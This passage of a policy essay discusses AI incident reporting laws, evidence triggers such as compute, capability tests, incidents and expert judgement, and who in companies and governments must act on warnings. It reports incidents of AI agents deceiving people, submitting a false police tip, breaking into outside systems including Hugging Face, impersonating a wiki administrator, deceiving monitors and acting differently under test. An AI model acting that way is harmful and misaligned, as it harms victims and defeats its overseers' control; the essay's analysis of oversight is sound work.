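None of the four instruments would normally have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police, either. A report would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, who would not have had to pass it on. The exception is SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which requires the developer to report to whichever authority is appropriate to the incident, including the local police. In other cases, the organisation that an AI agent has misled or broken into may be the last to hear about it, although it may be the only one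 able to limit the damage.

Anthropic did more than these laws required. It notified the police and the other government agencies involved, briefed the White House and published an account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. A company in more financial trouble, or with a worse incident, might have disclosed less.

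### Who decides what counts

Under all four instruments, the developer's own staff make the first judgment about whether to report an incident, by reading the logs and comparing what they find with the definition. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody else has the logs. Developers also have some reason to be honest, because a large developer that hides a reportable incident risks a penalty, and SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

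This reply is convincing for incidents with a visible victim. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company can complain, and the regulator can then ask why the developer didn't report it. The reply is much less convincing when the only evidence is in the developer's own records, as when a model deceives its monitors during a test. In that case the regulator would probably have to rely on a whistleblower or ask about every incident, as the Commission did in its autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

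The definitions also leave out near misses, which are often the most useful warnings because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. SB 53 did not cover even the breach of Hugging Face, an omission that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

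The usual objection to reporting near misses is that regulators would receive too many to handle. This has some force, because an authority that received every transcript flagged in a company's first search would learn nothing useful. When Anthropic searched its records for unauthorised access, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, but the second stage found only four incidents of that severity, all of which the company already knew about.

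But this is mainly an argument against reporting raw alarms. A developer could report only the cases its own staff had confirmed, and group the milder ones. Anthropic's October report does roughly this, with four categories that include exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a fee or access token to reach data. The EU's code also calls for near-miss data, but only where it seems connected to a serious incident. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state could fairly easily add confirmed near misses to those summaries.

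Changing SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident" will probably take a new law. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to three of the law's definitions each year, but this isn't one of them. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), but his order can't rewrite the statute. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance around the world.

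### Whether the clock rewards not looking

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it a reason not to search very hard. Discovery can be slow even when a company is searching. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's fourth break-in, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic missed the relevant records in its July review and found them in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator. Under a rule like SB 53's, a developer in this position would have 15 days to report, starting in August, seven months after the event.

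One argument for starting the reporting deadline at discovery is that developers can't report incidents they don't know about. A deadline that ran from the incident itself would punish honest companies for late discoveries, and might tempt them to hide an old incident once the deadline had passed. Anthropic also went well beyond its duties when it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Its lawyers might have advised against this if the law had made each late discovery an offence.

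Both points can be right, because the better remedy is a duty to search for incidents. Suppose a company checks its logs every 90 days and incidents happen at random times. An incident then goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to three saves at most 12 days. Checking every week cuts the average delay before discovery to three and a half days, which saves more than 41. How often developers check could therefore matter more than the difference between California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one.

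The EU's code comes closest to such a duty. Signatories commit to methods for identifying serious incidents, which can include reviewing police and media reports and making it easy for users to report problems. The code sets no minimum frequency for searching logs. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It fines them if they don't follow their own plan, but a company can choose an undemanding plan.

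### Which governments see the reports

California keeps incident reports out of its public records. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised yearly summary, so readers won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). When deciding whether to share a report, the state must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. SB 53 lists Californian and federal bodies as possible recipients, but not other states or foreign governments.

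The legislature's reason for keeping incident reports confidential is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw. Companies may also write more candidly if they don't expect their reports to be published. The safety concern is a weaker reason to withhold a report from another government that uses the same model in its hospitals and can keep the report confidential. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but doesn't require it to. A short notice naming the model, the kind of failure and the available protection would often be enough, and would reveal few trade secrets.

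California could stop receiving some reports. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least substantially as strict. The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reported in October that the White House was requiring AI companies to report security incidents. If California accepted such a requirement as a substitute, developers would write one report instead of two, but the state would depend on the federal government to learn about incidents at companies in California.

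## What evidence should trigger a response

An authority that receives an incident report or a tip has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. If it has agreed on a trigger in advance, it has already made most of that decision. Four kinds of evidence could serve as triggers for advanced AI: the amount of computing used to train a model, the model's capabilities in tests, an incident, and the judgement of experts.

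### Four kinds of trigger

None of the four has a long enough record to calculate how often it is wrong, so this comparison is a rough judgement.

| Trigger | How early it fires | How a company could game it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Undercount it, or shift work to after training | Often: it flags harmless models and misses efficient ones |
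| Measured capability | After some training, ideally before release | Run a weak test, or dispute the result | More as models outgrow the test |
| Incident | After something has gone wrong | Don't search, or don't disclose | Few false alarms, but many missed dangers |
| Expert judgement | At any time | Withhold the evidence experts need | Depends on the experts and what they can see |

A company has to plan a large training run well ahead, so a regulator could use a compute threshold to learn of a coming model before anyone could test it. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, and it gets rougher as developers learn to train more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about three years and four months.

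Capability tests come later but measure something much closer to the danger, and can still leave time to act. For example, METR, the outside evaluator, recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 (METR, 2026), almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model.

However, a test can't detect further increases in capability once the best models get nearly everything right. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the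 company believes.

An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, but it comes late, and outsiders may hear of it even later. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months, before the public did, that its agents had taken over a German wiki. Incidents do get companies to act. After the incidents of summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

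The main reason to include experts is that they can warn about a danger before anyone has built a test for it. Their error rate is harder to measure, because they seldom give a probability and a date with a warning. They also depend on the other three kinds of evidence, much of which companies hold.

### The thresholds companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. More joined later. According to Longterm Wiki, each company promised to publish a safety framework and define thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable".

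Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. The promise is strong, but each company decides where its threshold lies, how to test for it and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Each company therefore has a financial reason to avoid finding that a model is too risky, since it would lose money by holding the model back.

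### What a company must do after crossing its own threshold

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed considerably since then. In 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, though it hadn't confirmed this, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2*, a summary of one of the company's safety documents, adds that when a new model is far more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must explain what this changes in its latest risk report. On the five-degree scale, this is a duty to give reasons, imposed by the company's own policy.

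Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that this version abandoned Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed to costly steps the company had taken anyway, such as delaying Mythos and blocking many biology requests.

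The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific about consequences. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so they could become weaker when competition is most intense.

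California can enforce a large developer's published framework, which gives the company's thresholds some force. Anthropic has a second document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers its duties under the EU's code of practice. Calvin complains that this second document contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company.

### Whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the biology threshold

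Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

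Much of the evidence came from people who used the model on difficult tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results from Anthropic's safety document:

- In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4.
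- No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how novel an idea was and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

The time savings are evidence of danger, while the feasibility scores and the poor judgement are evidence against it. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. The estimate of working days rose by nearly 80 per cent from one model to the other without changing the verdict. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic's decision was sensible, but they can't check whether it followed a rule unless Anthropic names a number.

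The test may also have understated what the model can do. Teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which were not necessarily due to the model. A group with better software might achieve more with the same model.

Repeating the test would be difficult. MCNAIR reviewed the same judgement for Mythos 5.1 and found that it depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with experts and non-experts. Such exercises require scarce specialists and access to a model with few safeguards. Anthropic also has a good reason not to publish every detail, since a full account of what worked could help somebody make a weapon.

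The decision has also become less clear-cut. Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" for Mythos 5, and was still somewhat uncertain for Mythos 5.1. In August the company updated its definition of the threshold for novel weapons. The new definition may be better, but it makes the decisions on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 harder to compare.

Despite the verdict, the public version has strong biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that this version, Fable, is the same underlying model as Mythos, which organisations must apply to use.

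### What METR could check

METR has had better access to Anthropic's evidence than most outsiders, and its reviews show that such access can reveal errors. In May 2026, it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of later evidence, but thought Anthropic's own evidence didn't establish this.

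In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

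The most serious doubt about a trigger is that a company's methods might give a reassuring result whether or not the danger is real. Such a result would be no evidence of safety, and the risk could grow without the company ever recording that the threshold had been crossed.

The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but the public could check only part of the basis for them.

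METR's conclusions in November cast doubt on one of Anthropic's own verdicts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In assessing Opus 5, Anthropic said the threshold would be crossed if a model came close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers, or if AI brought about a "dramatic" acceleration of progress.

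Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated the acceleration of research at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. He disagrees with the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold. More access would narrow the range, but it can't settle whether 1.9 counts as "dramatic" unless Anthropic says beforehand what number does.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside evaluators to publish much more of the evidence behind these claims, so that other scientists can form their own view. Publishing evidence would work better for containment and monitoring than for biology, where the evidence can be dangerous.

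### An invented example

Simple arithmetic helps to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of new models have a certain dangerous capability, and that a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

Out of 20,000 models, 400 are dangerous and the test flags 320 of them. It also flags 980 of the 19,600 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

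320 / (320 + 980) ≈ 25 per cent

Now give the flagged models a second test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently. It flags 256 of the 320 dangerous models and 49 of the 980 harmless ones:

256 / (256 + 49) ≈ 84 per cent

Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 100 units, an information request a loss of 0.1 and a market restriction a loss of 30, and that either measure would prevent the harm completely. The request is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 0.1 per cent, and the restriction if it is above 30 per cent. The first alarm therefore justifies a request but not a restriction. The second justifies a restriction, although about one in six restricted models would be harmless.

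The request is worthwhile even before any test, because 2 per cent is well above 0.1 per cent. A regulator with these numbers should question every developer routinely and use alarms mainly to decide what to ask.

The result changes if the tests share a blind spot. In the extreme case, the second test always gives the same answer as the first, so it adds no information:

| Test results | Probability of danger if the errors are independent | If the second test always repeats the first |
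|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 84% | 25% |
| One alarm | 25% | 25% |
| One clear result | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Two clear results | 0.09% | 0.4% |

If the two tests overlap completely, two alarms no longer justify a restriction, and two clear results no longer justify dropping the inquiry. Wrongly dropping it may be the worse mistake because nobody would look again. If the overlap is partial, and half the harmless models that set off the first test have a feature that is certain to set off the second, the probability that a model is harmful after two alarms is only about 33 per cent, barely enough for a restriction.

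In practice, tests of AI models are rarely independent. A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in two different tests for that reason. Incidents can also share a cause. Anthropic reports that its models broke into outside systems in four evaluations, all built by the same partner and connected to the internet by a misconfiguration. Those four break-ins are weaker evidence of a general problem than four with unrelated causes would be.

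A restriction may also avert only part of the harm. If it averts half, the probability has to exceed 60 per cent to justify it, and two independent alarms are still enough. If it averts a third, the probability has to exceed 90 per cent, and two alarms are not enough. A restriction could easily be that ineffective if the model's weights are already public.

The 2 per cent starting estimate is probably the least reliable number, since nobody knows how common a dangerous capability is before testing for it. An official who started from 10 per cent would reach 64 per cent after a single alarm and could reasonably restrict the model at once. Officials with different starting estimates can therefore reach different decisions from the same test results.

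### Fixed triggers or discretion

A fixed trigger is most useful when the owner would prefer not to act, for example a week before a major release. Anthropic faced a decision of this kind after testing how well a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

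Both reasons are good, but they are also the kind a company under commercial pressure would look for, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. A fixed trigger would have required Anthropic to treat the model as over the threshold until a better test showed otherwise.

The same case also shows a problem with fixed triggers. If the test was saturated, a rule based on it would soon flag every new model, including harmless ones, and people would stop taking the rule seriously. Fixed triggers can also miss dangers that nobody foresaw. Hardly anyone would have written a threshold for agents that use an old German wiki as a message board and, as Moody describes, imitate its administrator by using a Cyrillic letter that looks nearly identical to a Latin one.

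How much discretion to allow should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. A mistaken information request does little harm, so a fixed trigger can start one automatically, and an inconclusive test can count as an alarm. A mistaken market restriction does much more, so a person should first judge whether the evidence is independent and whether the restriction would work. Matching discretion to harm also eases the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

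Each fixed threshold should also have an expiry date, perhaps a year after its adoption. Someone would then have to renew or replace it, instead of discovering during an emergency that every model passes the test or none does.

### Thresholds that governments would set

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that decisions on thresholds would follow in France. The Paris summit of February 2025 didn't produce any.

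In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. A red line is a simple kind of trigger, and rival governments may find it easier to agree on a few prohibitions than on a scale of risk. But a ban on AI that escapes human control, for example, still needs a test for when a model is too close to escaping.

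In the United States, the SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast capabilities grow would go out of date more slowly than a fixed score, because they would adjust as the most advanced models improve. However, they require a measure of capability that doesn't saturate, which evaluators are finding hard to build.

Legislators also have to decide how much evidence a government needs before it can act. Calvin argues that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a company's model. In the invented example, a law requiring 95 per cent certainty would forbid a restriction even after two independent alarms, although the expected harm would be almost three times the cost of acting.

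Cotra thinks the industry will probably need technical standards that apply to every company worldwide, but that nobody yet understands the current risk well enough to write them. This is a good argument against setting a permanent threshold for taking models off the market, but a much weaker one against thresholds for demanding information, since those would help produce the evidence she thinks is missing.

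## Who must act, by when, and what happens if they do not

Even with an agreed trigger, somebody has to decide what to do once the evidence arrives. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France practised this. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In a second round, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

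In the exercises, the officials had no threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They couldn't test FlowGPT independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to share. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Talks with other countries were too slow to help. The organisers wrote some of these difficulties into the scenario, so the exercises don't show how common they would be. But even experienced participants found it hard to improvise.

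### Proposals for AI emergencies

A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. The report, written for the research organisation RAND, recommends that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, that governments consider mandatory reporting, and that everyone coordinate better. Coordination is useful, but it doesn't settle who decides when a developer and a ministry disagree.

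*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) assigns the response to a government agency. Before releasing a model, a provider would have to write a "national security case" for it. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the provider would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency effort to contain the model.

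Suppose a company claims that its agents can't leave their test environment. If one got out and did no damage, the company would have to report the escape under this definition, although California's SB 53 would not count it as an incident. The definition therefore covers many near misses. However, companies write the claims themselves, and few events would count as evidence against a vague one, so the agency would need the power to reject a poor case.

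In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants the government to have emergency powers. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes the centre as reporting in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to TIME, the powers would let officials compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to a model. A minister could use such powers within hours, but could also misuse them against a company whose model had only embarrassed the government. A British order would cut off only users in Britain, and the developer could keep running the model elsewhere.

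Some proposals would assign AI emergencies to organisations that already handle other emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) would build on China's emergency management system, which has had a single national framework since the early 2000s. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning for the US government. Existing emergency services have staff to answer calls at night, and a new AI office might not have them for years, but few of those staff would know how to question a developer about its logs.

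What these organisations should do depends on how serious the loss of control is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades it by severity and persistence, from a deviation that people can correct to a permanent loss. Gruetzemacher's (2026) framework for the period after people have lost control divides the work into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to reduce harm). Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. This is a strong reason to settle the early steps in advance.

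### The Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed an international AI safety body. In June 2026, a US export ban forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, a former central banker, said the suspension showed the danger of depending on a few powerful models, and he compared that dependence to the links between banks before the 2008 crisis (The Next Web, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). In September he said that a "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, took the idea to the G7 on 22 September and said the board would evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

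The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators agree on standards there, and each country then applies them through its own laws. The board can't order a bank to do anything. A technology board of the same kind couldn't stop a release either, so its warnings would have the first degree of binding force unless member governments promised to act on them. Twenty governments could still share one good set of tests instead of each building their own, and they would all learn of a bad result at once.

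The United States is the largest obstacle. In the week of Solomon's G7 call, Canada and 19 other countries urged stronger oversight of AI while the US government rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Without American support, the board could probably test American models before release only if the companies agreed.

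It is also unclear how hard Canada is pushing. Asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026)). On 3 December he said something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026)), so the board still had no members, staff or owner.

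It also has competitors. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, António Guterres asked UN member states to start talks on a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A week later Britain announced the Manchester Compact. Governments could easily spend 2027 deciding which forum to use.

### Using the powers the EU already has

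In November, three AI policy organisations sent EU leaders an open letter asking them to support Canada's board, Uuk reports. Their main demand, however, is that the European Commission fully use its existing powers, up to fines and market removal. The Commission already has the responsibility and the powers to act, but there is no rule for when it must escalate.

The organisations addressed the letter to the European Council, where the heads of government meet. These leaders can press the Commission, but they can't order it to do what the organisations asked, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. The same rule protects enforcement from a leader who wants to shield a national company.

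Companies might object that harsher enforcement would lead them to release models later in Europe. The letter argues that the measures would benefit European companies. This is plausible for those that depend on other companies' models, but less so for those that would be fined.

The letter's other demand for enforcement, checking what providers declare about themselves, is partly practicable. For computing, an official could use records of the chips a company owned or rented. Suppose a company declares 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Its records show 10,000 chips running for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), each capable of 10^15 operations per second and achieving 40 per cent of that:

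10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

The model would be over the threshold, and the official would have good reason to ask more questions. The company might answer that the chips spent some of that time on another project, so the check can't prove the declaration was false.

In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group call for Europe to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. They also want stronger testing for uses of AI that are difficult to reverse.

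### Who owns a risk inside a company

Measure 8.1 of the EU's code of practice sets out how a provider should divide responsibility for systemic risk. If an agent under test got out onto the internet, the four responsibilities would typically fall to these people:

- Risk ownership: executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research. They manage the risk and lead the response to a serious incident.
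- Risk support and monitoring: an executive such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or product development and can check on those who do.
- Risk oversight: a committee of the board, which supervises the whole process.
- Risk assurance: internal auditors and sometimes outside ones, who report to the board on whether the process is adequate.

Ownership goes to the head of research, who can stop the tests at once, whereas a chief risk officer would first have to persuade somebody. Stopping the tests would hurt the head of research's own project, so the other three responsibilities exist partly to catch an owner who puts the schedule first.

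Providers have to describe this division of responsibility in their safety frameworks, so the AI Office can see who should answer a warning. According to the European Commission, Measure 8.2 also requires these people to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, which is much harder for an outsider to check.

### The matching owner in government

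Governments have bodies that roughly match three of the four responsibilities. The matches in the table are approximate.

| Responsibility | Company | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Scientific panel | AI Security Institute | The Commerce Department's testing centre |
| Oversight | Board committee | European Parliament and AI Board | Parliamentary committees | Congress |
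| Assurance | Auditors | European Court of Auditors | National Audit Office | Government Accountability Office |
| Ownership | Head of research | The Commission, through the AI Office | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The EU comes closest to assigning responsibility for acting, although its rules name an office rather than a person. In Britain, an MP asked in February 2026 how the government coordinates preparedness for loss of control across departments. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, began the answer with the AI Security Institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament. Someone other than the researchers still has to decide what to do with their findings.

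In the United States, a serious case would probably reach the White House. RAND runs exercises in which participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council during an AI crisis. The committee recommends a response, and the president decides. That may be right for a national emergency, but no president can read every report of an escaped AI agent, so someone lower in the government needs to be responsible for the smaller cases.

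A minister also has different incentives from a head of research. The company and its customers will complain if the minister halts a model and no harm occurs, but many other people will share the blame if the minister waits and harm does occur. The head of a regulator with a fixed term in office would probably be a better person to make the decision, because that person's job depends less on short-term news coverage.

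### Choices in designing the system

A single owner should probably be responsible for acting on warnings, with a named deputy for nights and holidays. Several owners would bring more expertise and be harder for a company to win over, but each could assume that another was dealing with the problem. Other bodies can still advise, preferably at the same time, since three bodies that each need two days would take six days in sequence but only two in parallel.

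The owner should also have to reply in writing to whoever sent the warning. American transport law offers a good model. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt it and must give reasons for a refusal. A similar rule for AI warnings would at least let experts know why theirs were rejected. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* describes the Phoenix memo of July 2001, in which an FBI agent warned about people of interest at flight schools in Arizona. Nobody at headquarters had to answer the memo or acted on it before the attacks of 11 September.

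The deadline should depend on the measure, because ninety days would be much too long when an AI agent is loose on the internet. A few hours are enough to decide whether to ask a company questions. A decision to take a model off the market should be allowed weeks, so that the company can be heard and someone can check the evidence.

A deadline is weak if nothing happens when an official misses it. Under EU merger law, if the Commission doesn't decide in time, the merger may go ahead. Officials rarely miss the date because they would lose their chance to object. A warning system could use the opposite default for mild measures, so that an information request goes out unless the responsible official refuses it. An automatic market ban would be too harsh, since a short delay at the regulator could close a business. If the official misses the deadline for deciding on a ban, the file should go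 to a higher authority.

Both sides need someone above the owner to appeal to. A company should be able to go to court. The experts should be able to go to the minister if the owner turns them down, perhaps only if a third of their panel supports the appeal, so that one persistent member can't appeal every case.

Interim measures apply while people check the facts. They should be narrow, such as disconnecting one model's agents from the internet, and they should expire after a fixed period.

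Other governments should hear warnings early. Shamir's officials disagreed over whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more broadly, including with possible adversaries. A short notice could go to all governments, with sensitive details reserved for allies. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that international organisations can set up crisis protocols without waiting for a treaty. The UN's digital technology office, for example, could write a protocol for AI incidents that cross borders.

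The last choice is how a measure ends. Officials will hesitate to impose a measure they don't know how to lift, and customers who depend on a model suffer for as long as it is unavailable. The rules should specify what evidence is enough to lift the measure and who confirms that evidence, and the measure should lapse if nobody renews it.

### A fictional warning

Suppose a country has passed a law based on these choices. The head of its AI regulator, the director, is responsible for every warning. The trigger is a credible report that an AI agent has entered an organisation's systems without permission. The interim measure lasts 14 days. During that time, a developer that wants to keep selling the model in the country may not let it act as an agent on the internet, either in tests or for customers.

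On Monday 1 March 2027, an IT manager at a hospital software company finds an intruder in the company's servers. The intruder is an AI agent that an American developer has been testing. The table gives the latest time for each decision.

| Latest time | Who decides | Decision | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | IT manager | Whether to report the intruder | The company fears bad publicity |
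| Monday, 13:00 | Regulator's duty officer | Whether the report meets the trigger | Nobody can tell whose agent it is |
| Tuesday, 13:00 | Developer's head of research | What to tell the regulator | The developer is still searching its logs |
| Wednesday, 13:00 | Director | Whether to impose the limit | The director wants another day |
| Thursday, 13:00 | Minister, if the director hasn't decided | The same | The developer has just promised to build a data centre |
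| Thursday, 13:00 | Nobody | The limit starts by default | The developer doesn't comply |
| Friday, 5 March | Judge | Whether to suspend the limit | The evidence is too technical for a quick hearing |
| Thursday, 18 March | Director | Whether to renew the limit | The tests aren't finished |

The limit could be in place by Tuesday afternoon if everyone decides promptly, but it starts 76 hours after the report if everyone uses all the time allowed. At the rate of the Hugging Face breach, agents would take about 11,000 actions in those 76 hours. That is too slow for the regulator to stop the attack, so the hospital software company has to shut the intruder out, as Hugging Face did, and the developer has to stop its test. The regulator's job is to warn other likely victims and prevent a second attack.

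The first serious delay is likely to come on Monday, when nobody knows whose agent it is. According to Oman Observer, OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The duty officer therefore sends the same questions to every developer with a capable enough model. Answering takes each of them some staff time, and one may recognise the pattern in its logs. On Monday afternoon the duty officer also sends hospitals a short technical notice, because officials in the European exercises found that specific advice to the most exposed organisations worked better than a broad warning or silence. Regulators abroad get a similar notice if the contact list is up to date.

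On Tuesday the developer says that the agent may be its own, but that it needs a week to be sure. An incomplete answer doesn't move the deadline in this system, so the director has to decide on Wednesday with the information available. If the time limit began only once the file was complete, the developer's answer would stop the case.

The director asks for another day, and the file goes to the minister. The developer's chief executive phones the minister on Wednesday evening. The minister can stop the limit only by signing a refusal, which a parliamentary committee will read. The minister does nothing, so the limit takes effect on Thursday at 13:00.

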